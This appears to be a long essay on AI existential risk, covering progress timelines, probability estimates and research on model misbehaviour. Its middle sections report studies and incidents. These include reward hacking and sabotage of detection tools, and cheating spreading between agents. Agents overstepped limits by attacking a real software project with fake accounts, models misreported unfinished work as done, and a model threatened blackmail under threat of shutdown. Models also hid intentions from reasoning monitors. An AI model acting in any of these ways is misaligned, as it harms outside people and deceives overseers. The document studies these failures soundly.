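Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a related argument, that people would have several chances to stop an AI before it could destroy them. They would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it get access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, advises against building an all-powerful doomsday computer.

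Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places without anyone having to give it power or resources. They see more hope in preventing one from being built, but people would have to recognise beforehand that a system was dangerous and agree not to make it. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposed in an open letter in 2023.

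The objection to the later checkpoints assumes that the AI is already a superintelligence. A system in the middle range might be able to break into some networks but still depend on people to run power stations and make chips, and people could then switch it off. So the checkpoint argument is much stronger if the middle range exists and lasts long enough for people to use it, which depends heavily on the speed of progress.

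### How long the middle range would last

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model succeeds at 50% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, now double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

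Nobody knows where the middle range begins or ends. Suppose for illustration that it runs from a horizon of one working week to a thousand times that, or about 20 working years. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so

10 × 3.6 months = 36 months.

At the seven months per doubling that METR estimated in early 2025, it would take almost six years. If AI speeds up AI research so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it would take about 23 months. Biologists also took 23 months to go from Berg's letter to the first official rules, and they had few commercial opponents. Governments took 13 years to go from the warning about CFCs to a treaty. On these assumptions, a company would have time to correct many faults, but governments could easily be too late.

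The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that is only about four months of progress.

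It is less clear that the tasks represent real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside the companies and a stricter standard, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. That length is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and forecasts based on benchmarks are at least 30 times longer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace, so the gap alone would delay the danger by only a year or two. Slower growth would matter more, because it would lengthen the middle range.

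OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a different impression of that growth. The company estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. In October, doubling the length of a task therefore lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. If the same drop applies to longer tasks, agents in October completed eight-to-sixteen-hour tasks about as often as they had completed two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of tasks they completed at that rate would then have quadrupled in seven months, doubling every three and a half, which is almost the same as METR's figure. This extrapolates from four numbers, and the mix of tasks may have changed. But it suggests that the length of tasks AI can sometimes complete is growing quickly, even if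 the length it can complete reliably is growing more slowly.

Progress could still slow down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously thought, but considers a runaway acceleration afterwards "far from inevitable", because experiments need computing power that better researchers can't replace. Others expect very little time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, now at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". According to the article, most people in the AI safety community expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

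AI's uneven progress also affects how well people can check it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are weaker where success is hard to measure. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. This weakness may delay the full automation of research, since choosing what to study also takes judgement. But for now, it also means that AI is speeding up the building of models more than the design of tests that would reveal their faults.

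### Who would see the warning signs

Customers can see whether a product works, but much of the evidence about dangerous AI exists only inside companies. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four outside researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that its models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. They saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, though they had little confidence in that conclusion.

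Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The reason is plausible, but outsiders can't check METR's conclusions without that evidence. Mother Jones notes that METR's access still depends on the company's policies, although Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. The study measured speed, which shows how long people might have to correct a mistake. It did not look for dangerous motives, and doing so would require even more access.

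Companies respond to problems they discover. OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that the growth picked up after its response to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The company had an obvious reason to fix a failure that had already embarrassed it. It has less reason to delay a profitable model because of a fault that nobody outside the company can see. Similarly, the makers of leaded petrol improved their factories after the deaths of 1924 but went on selling the fuel.

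## How trained AI systems behave without specific corrections

Companies can correct only the faults that somebody finds, so it matters how a model behaves before anyone has looked for faults. People call this the model's default behaviour, but the phrase is unclear without a stated baseline, as is a prediction of disaster.

A company first pretrains a language model by having a neural network learn to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. The result, called a base model, can continue any kind of writing but has not been trained in how to behave. The company then trains it to act as an assistant, using example answers, human ratings and tasks that a computer can mark. The model's default behaviour might mean what the base model would do, what the assistant does after this ordinary training, or what the assistant would do if something in the training rewarded bad behaviour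 and the company did not fix it.

### After pretraining on text

The internet contains a lot of fiction about murderous machines and research about deceptive ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether base models learn from such writing how an AI should act. The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far smaller than the leading systems. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds, roughly 9% of the total. For the last two, they added invented stories, articles and papers, about 1% of the text, in which an AI facing a high-stakes choice acted badly in one version and well in the other.

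The researchers then gave each version 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the invented documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they show whether the models applied what they had learned to new situations. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

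| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would take the misaligned action half the time. The version trained on ordinary text did only slightly better, so it had neither a consistent tendency to seize power nor a strong preference for the good action. Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and it helped just as much in situations the added documents hadn't covered.

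Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same assistant training. Even when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version first trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the version first trained on text about well-behaved AI. So the assistant training did not erase what the models had learned earlier. But its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests, and better-targeted ones might have closed the gap. The researchers also had the resources for only one training run of each version. The test had models choose between two written options, which shows what a model predicts an AI assistant would do. That may differ from what the model does with real tools over several days.

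A warning about AI could in this way help bring about what it warns of. The evidence for this is modest. Extra documents about bad AI made no difference on the textbook scenarios, and after assistant training, the model pretrained with them behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Adding good examples looks like a better remedy than asking people to stop writing about the danger. It worked even when the researchers added the examples only in the last tenth of pretraining, and it lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

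### When a fault stays in the training

A small amount of bad training data can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't tell the user. This is the flawed-code experiment that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. On unrelated questions chosen to bring out the effect, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model almost never did. The effect almost vanished when the user in the examples asked for the same insecure code to teach a security class. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code.

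Other researchers soon reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, including models as small as half a billion parameters. A team at OpenAI traced it to an internal pattern of activity resembling a "toxic persona", and found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour could reverse it. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent the effect.

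Companies sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident when training AI models. The most common case is reward hacking, in which a model earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a computer or person marks its work. For example, a model asked to write a program might write code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens if developers let a model keep cheating during training. They gave a model documents or instructions describing several ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming exercises from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave worse on tests of quite different things, in ways nobody had trained it to. It tried to sabotage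 the work 12% of the time when the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating. When they asked simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to fake good behaviour in about half its answers.

Ordinary safety training only partly repaired the model. After training on chat-like conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. Three methods did work: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises. This last method, called inoculation prompting, cut the misbehaviour elsewhere by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated in almost every exercise, presumably because a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to see itself as a cheater.

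So if developers know about a fault and ignore it, the fault can spread. The experiment can't show how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers taught the model how to cheat and picked exercises that allowed it. It does show that the fault may be easy to fix once somebody understands the cause.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Released models already have whatever corrections their makers thought necessary. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how such models behave in teams, using 20,111 AI agents. About 16,000 used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get round the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

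Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which promised to accept any code that passed the tests the agents could see. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Removing it from the team instructions reduced the number of cheaters to 4 of 68.

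Once the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents may have taken the label as permission. Consistent with this, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the cheating from 96% to 68%. Another explanation is that the record showed agents a method that worked. That would explain why, when Vaid had an AI reviewer judge the submissions and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated.

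In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated if someone had. The timing matters for the same reason as in human organisations, where it is easier to object to a practice before the boss has approved it.

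The cheating mostly faded outside the original conversation. When the same conversation continued, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem cheated on the second 70% of the time, against 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. The cheating depended mainly on what was in the conversation, so restarting the agents would remove most of it. It could become permanent if a company later used such records as training data, but Vaid did not test this.

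Models also differed greatly. In each of 84 trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. This is good evidence that it rarely cheats, but not that it never does, because a model that cheated 3.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not cheating in 84 trials. Vaid cites another 2026 study, with a different set-up, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the 84 trials don't prove that one company's models are always more honest.

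All the tasks were programming problems with one incorrect test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results show how some released models behave when a test is wrong, but they don't measure how often those models cheat in general.

### The July 2026 incident

Vaid's agents could cheat only on exercises, but in July 2026 some agents acted against real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. To see the most they could do, it had left the internet connected and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against people or organisations outside the exercise. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's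 Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic, and the institute stopped every run within about an hour. It found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance narrowly prevented damage that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped.

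Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible without leaving the exercise, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sufficient. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. This is a small example of what Omohundro described, in which a system uses harmful means to pursue a harmless goal. But the agents' goal was to retrieve one piece of data, not to gain lasting power, and none tried to break out of AISI's closed test environment.

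In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation into how failures of alignment had contributed. One possible explanation was that the agents may have believed everything they touched was simulated. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers replayed the situation with an edited summary of events, which stated that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall, and the model often agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked. In its written reasoning, the model tended to conclude wrongly that the target was simulated, and it never made the opposite mistake. AISI called this motivated reasoning, because an honest misunderstanding should produce errors in both directions.

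Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record, an unusually tempting moment after the agent's first attempts had failed. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 took some unsanctioned action in about 21% of all of AISI's runs.

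XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have recognised the test. These explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose a model attacks 20% of the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises half of all tests, researchers will see an attack rate of 10%. If a later model recognises 90% of tests, they will see a rate of 2%, although its behaviour in real situations hasn't changed.

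Companies can partly avoid this problem by searching records of what models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which the company ran after four other incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during badly configured tests. The search found no others as severe, which suggests that such incidents are rare inside the company. It doesn't show how likely a model is to misbehave when it has an opportunity, because most of the transcripts probably offered none. An earlier, narrower search had also missed one of the four incidents.

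Tests can also exaggerate bad behavior. In a widely reported 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave models a fictional inbox showing that a man planned to shut the AI down and was having an affair, and some models threatened to expose him. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that the researchers had closed off the models' other options one by one until blackmail was almost the only one left. The researchers defended this as a way to show what the danger could look like. That is a fair use of a worst case, but the result shows little about what a model would do by default. In a less contrived test, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four leading models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

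### Does alignment happen by default?

The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that language models get better at following their developers' intentions with more training. In Garriga-Alonso's account, models learn from pretraining what people consider good and bad, and a modest amount of further training pushes them towards the good. This evidence contradicts the classic story of doom, which predicts that the more strongly developers train a model to score well, the more its goals will drift from theirs.

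Garriga-Alonso thinks that apparent cases of AI misbehavior mostly come from confusion about what people want. In one test, a model acting as a trader received an illegal tip while its managers pressured it to make money. It made the trade and concealed the reason. Garriga-Alonso compares it to a subordinate who takes a manager's hint. When the researchers strongly discouraged such trades in the instructions, the model almost never made them. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave cut a model's rate of lies from 25% to 5% by training it partly on the output of a lie detector that reads its internal activity. Reward hacking is rarer than Garriga-Alonso expected, and models admit to it when asked.

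*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws on its author's long experience of giving models difficult work, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It reports that the models oversold their results, skipped the hard parts and claimed to have finished. One model, asked to convert a program to a new design, wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. In another case, a set-up script printed errors and failed, but the model reported that the job was done. On some very hard tasks, models cheated well over half the time, and their write-ups often misled the other models that the author used as reviewers.

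The two accounts agree on more than their titles suggest. Redwood's author hasn't seen models lie directly and deliberately, and doesn't think they have coherent bad goals or are sabotaging anyone. The author thinks training on hard-to-check tasks rewards work that looks successful, so models pick up a jumble of habits for looking successful. Both accounts also report that a model will usually admit what it did if asked directly. Garriga-Alonso takes this as a sign of good values, while Redwood's author takes it as a sign that the model had the information all along and didn't volunteer it, which would count as pathological dishonesty in a human colleague.

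Garriga-Alonso and Cotra also use different baselines. Garriga-Alonso wants companies to keep doing "all the obvious things for alignment" and expects today's tools, including lie detectors and safety training, to be enough. Cotra predicts what happens without specific countermeasures. The two predictions conflict only in part, because Cotra doesn't count some of those tools as specific countermeasures.

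Each case has weaknesses. Redwood's has no control group and rests mainly on one user's experience with models since replaced by their maker. The tasks were chosen to push those models to their limits, and the author admits that people who closely supervise a model on ordinary programming probably see fewer of these problems. But later experiments fit the account well. Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule to produce work that would pass, which is hard to describe as confusion about what people wanted.

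The AISI replays also count against Garriga-Alonso's view, because clearer information about the target made no difference to Mythos 5's behavior. They don't refute the trading example, in which an instruction determined what the model did. Telling a model that a person is real is different from telling it not to attack, and AISI's original test didn't include an instruction not to attack. Still, most people would expect a well-meaning assistant to refrain from attacking a real person without being told to.

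### How easily faults yield to effort

Once researchers can measure a fault, they can often reduce it quickly, and AI can now do much of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its score on several tests. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The agents couldn't see the test questions, copy a stronger model's answers or submit a method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

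For all ten faults, the best method improved the model on a test that the agents had never worked on. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

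In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated audit of all ten faults to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after the full training, scored 72%. The winning method needed about 2,400 examples, while published methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands.

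The automated researchers also showed the kind of fault they were trying to fix. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed as cheating. In most of these cases an agent reran the same training, hoping to get a better score by chance, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan. None of the cheating methods ended up among the reported ones. The successful methods may also have made the small models somewhat worse at following instructions. Performance dropped in all ten cases, and although each drop was within the margin of error, ten out of ten is unlikely to be chance.

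The wrong correction can teach a model to hide a fault instead of dropping it. Vaid describes an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models under strong training kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in their reasoning. A company that looked only at the monitor's reports would have thought the cheating had stopped.

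Redwood's author expected effort to remove many of the faults described in the April essay. The author gave about a 70% chance that the same behaviour, on tasks of similar relative difficulty, would be much rarer within a year, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. But the author thought something similar was very likely to persist where experts disagree about what good work looks like. Commercial pressure does little to correct misleading arguments about questions that are hard to check, and much of AI safety research consists of such questions.

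### Extending the evidence to far more capable systems

The experiments suggest that after pretraining alone, a model has no firm disposition to behave well, and what it has read about AI shifts its choices considerably. After ordinary training it mostly does what people ask, but it may cut corners or deceive when the task is very hard, when a false result would score well or when nobody checks. None of these researchers found a released model pursuing a long-term plan against people. Today's models behave better than many people would expect from the theory of alien goals, but worse than an employer would tolerate in a person. Their behaviour also depends on a great deal of correction, so it isn't evidence that they would behave well if companies stopped correcting them.

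Garriga-Alonso expects the good behaviour to continue because developers can use each well-behaved model to help supervise and train the next. The Sonnet 5 trial is a first example, in which one model improved another that was slightly ahead of it. But that method works only where there is a score to improve. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults have no test yet, because they were rare or harmless in weaker models. Other faults may appear only during work that lasts for days, which makes them slow to test for. An agent that can judge a method in half an hour can try 96 in 48 hours, but if each judgement takes three days, it can try only ten in a month. Abilities are often quicker to measure, so alignment could improve steadily and still fall behind them.

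Redwood's author also describes how corrections might select for a dangerous kind of model. If training keeps rewarding work that only looks good, and companies discard any model whose cheating shows up in use, the surviving models will include honest ones and possibly ones that cheat in training but not where customers would notice. A schemer, which behaves well now in order to gain power later, would survive for the same reason. Inoculation prompting may reduce this danger, because a model that has permission to cheat during training has less to hide. Nobody has shown that this selection is happening, and the habits the author saw in April were too clumsy to look like a plan.

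Garriga-Alonso answers that researchers would have seen signs of scheming by now. Today's models write out much of their reasoning and aren't yet good at concealing things in it. Nobody has found plans for a takeover there, although the idea appears in the text the models learned from. This is the best evidence for optimism, because a plan would be easiest to catch now, before models are capable of taking over. The evidence will become weaker if models learn to reason without writing everything down, or if companies train them to keep objectionable content out of their written reasoning.

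Neither side can directly test what a model would do with a real chance to take control. But researchers could check whether misbehaviour falls as much in everyday work, where a model has little reason to suspect a test, as it does in evaluations. If it did, today's record would be a much better guide to the next generation of models. This is unsettled even for existing models, as the disagreement over why newer Claude models did better in the AISI replays shows.

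## How published probabilities depend on the assumed response

Nobody can yet test what an AI would do with a real chance to take control, so any number for the danger is an estimate. Published estimates range from about 0.1% to 75%, partly because forecasters assume different responses, often without stating them.

### Toby Ord's two figures

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. In *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord said that this is "not a business as usual estimate", and that the risk is about one in three if people go on mostly ignoring these dangers while their power grows. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and thinks people will probably remove one and could remove both if they really tried.

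Ord's one-in-six estimate is a forecast that accounts for the response he expects, while his one-in-three estimate is a warning about the risk under business as usual. He chose the forecast as his main figure because, like the IPCC, he finds business as usual hard to define.

A single forecast also doesn't show what kind of response the forecaster expects. If the risk without a response is one in three, someone who is sure that people will halve it would say one in six. So would someone who sees an even chance that people will remove it entirely and an even chance that they will do nothing. The first person should work on improving the response, and the second on making sure that one happens. Ord expects near misses to prompt people to act, but that is less likely with an AI that behaves well until it can succeed.

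Ord got his 10% figure for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. By his reasoning, someone who is certain that such an AI is coming should put the risk at 20%.

Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, a larger margin than the gap between his two baselines. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* argues that even this range is too confident, and that it isn't clear whether his one-in-ten estimate covers only AI that seizes power or also deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of control.

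### Similar numbers, different claims

In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the new figure holds even if researchers make no further progress on alignment, so he didn't reach it by expecting a stronger response. He lowered it because current models were better aligned than he had expected and he is optimistic about using trusted models to supervise stronger ones. If his old figure allowed for future progress, the difference between the two figures understates how much his view of the technology changed.

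Dalrymple's assumption still leaves room for a response, because companies could keep using their current methods and governments could regulate them. But it is much weaker than the assumption behind Ryan Greenblatt's lowest figure, 7%, which is that governments have the will to cooperate internationally and developers invest heavily in safety. The two men give almost the same number, but Dalrymple thinks the risk is already that low, while Greenblatt thinks it would take a huge effort to get there.

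Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" is harder to interpret because it specifies neither the disaster nor the assumed response. He also believes that the right choices could make the risk very small, so the 25% presumably averages over good and bad choices, but we can't tell from the number alone how likely he thinks good choices are.

### Multiplying the steps to disaster

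Breaking an estimate into parts is one way to make its assumptions visible. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, listed six things that would all have to happen for AI to disempower humanity by 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Responses that Carlsmith allows for |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | None |
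| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | None |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look good enough to use | 40% | Alignment research, testing, and companies' fear of regulation and lawsuits |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Corrections after smaller failures |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | A worldwide reaction to the damage |
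| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

The result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

Carlsmith's 5% is a forecast, because the probabilities behind it already include people's attempts to correct mistakes. If dangerous systems, once built, were certain to do great damage and then disempower everyone, the product of those probabilities would rise to about 20%. Corrections account for at most the difference, since Carlsmith also allows that the systems might be too limited to do so much harm.

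In 2021, optimistic and pessimistic values for the steps gave overall estimates from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Harms's objection to multiplying the probabilities of stages applies here too. Somebody who gives every step 80% gets 26% with six steps and 7% with twelve, although the longer list may describe the same events in more detail. To check for this, Carlsmith rebuilt the argument with three steps and again got about 5%, but he admits that his familiarity with the longer version probably influenced the result. Using very few steps has the opposite problem, because it hides how much has to happen.

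The total is also a lower bound. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for other paths to disaster, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity.

### Multiplying the ways survival could fail

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with the ways humanity might survive. They find four:

- The science proves too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
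- People ban research that would make AI that powerful.
- AI becomes that powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- AI has destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The risk is about 66% if each has a 90% chance of failing, and 0.01% if each has a 10% chance. Moderate disagreements about each route can therefore lead to much larger disagreements about the total risk.

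This changes who has to defend a claim. A sceptic can answer Carlsmith by calling one of his steps speculative, but Cappelen and colleagues want the sceptic to say how humanity survives and to defend that story. Somebody who gives an 80% chance that scientific limits or a ban will stop powerful AI must still give at least a 75% chance to safe goals or reliable oversight if neither does, to keep the risk at 5% or below (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes the method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for exceptions. The arithmetic doesn't justify that assumption, so it needs a separate defence.

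Both methods multiply the probabilities of conditions that must all hold for disaster to occur, since disaster requires every route to survival to fail. Somebody who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would get a 1.6% probability of disaster from Carlsmith's six steps and 6% from the four routes. These results differ only because the number of questions differs.

The more important difference is in what people may leave out. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), Leonard Dung points out that forgetting a route to survival makes the estimate too high. His example is a world with many superhuman AIs, in which the friendly ones restrain the others. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth route and agree that their method gives an upper bound in principle. They doubt that the bound is far too high, and compare the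 method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. They argue that once you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, the friend will seldom stay away for any other reason. This comparison is too favourable to their method, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have never seen a civilisation survive superintelligence.

Carlsmith's 5% and Cappelen and colleagues' 66% cover different periods, so they are not a lower and upper bound on the same risk. Carlsmith's estimate ends in 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. If the 66% risk were spread evenly over 2,000 years, it would be about 0.05% a year, or 2.6% over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, which is about half of Carlsmith's estimate. The risk would probably not be spread evenly, but someone who estimates 66% over the longer period may still be less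 worried about the next few decades than someone who estimates 5% by 2070.

### When one failure makes another more likely

Both methods go wrong if people estimate each part separately and multiply the results as if the parts were independent. Suppose you can't decide between two views of AI. On the pessimistic view, each of the four routes to survival has a 90% chance of failing, and on the optimistic view each has a 10% chance. If you think the views equally likely, each route taken alone has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying gives 6%. But the correct risk is the average of the two views:

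0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33.

The first answer is too low because one route's failure makes the pessimistic view much more probable, which raises the chance that the next route will fail from 50% to 82%. Cappelen and colleagues ask for these adjusted figures, and so does Carlsmith, who thinks people find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier steps came true.

Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that the layers of safety are related in a way that should lead even somebody with no opinion about them to expect a higher risk than simple multiplication suggests. Cappelen and colleagues say the challenges to each route are structurally independent, but they also write that the conflicts that make alignment hard would make oversight hard too.

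Success by one route can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. Better oversight has reduced the chance of a ban, which is the preparedness paradox again. An estimate that raised the chance of oversight but kept the chance of a ban the same would leave out this effect.

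### What happens when the two sides talk

For an adversarial collaboration published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI to see whether discussion would bring their estimates closer together. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events, gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

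Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point. Even evidence that made a sceptic ten times as worried would raise an estimate of 0.12% only to 1.2%. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about when harm would come and how bad it would be.

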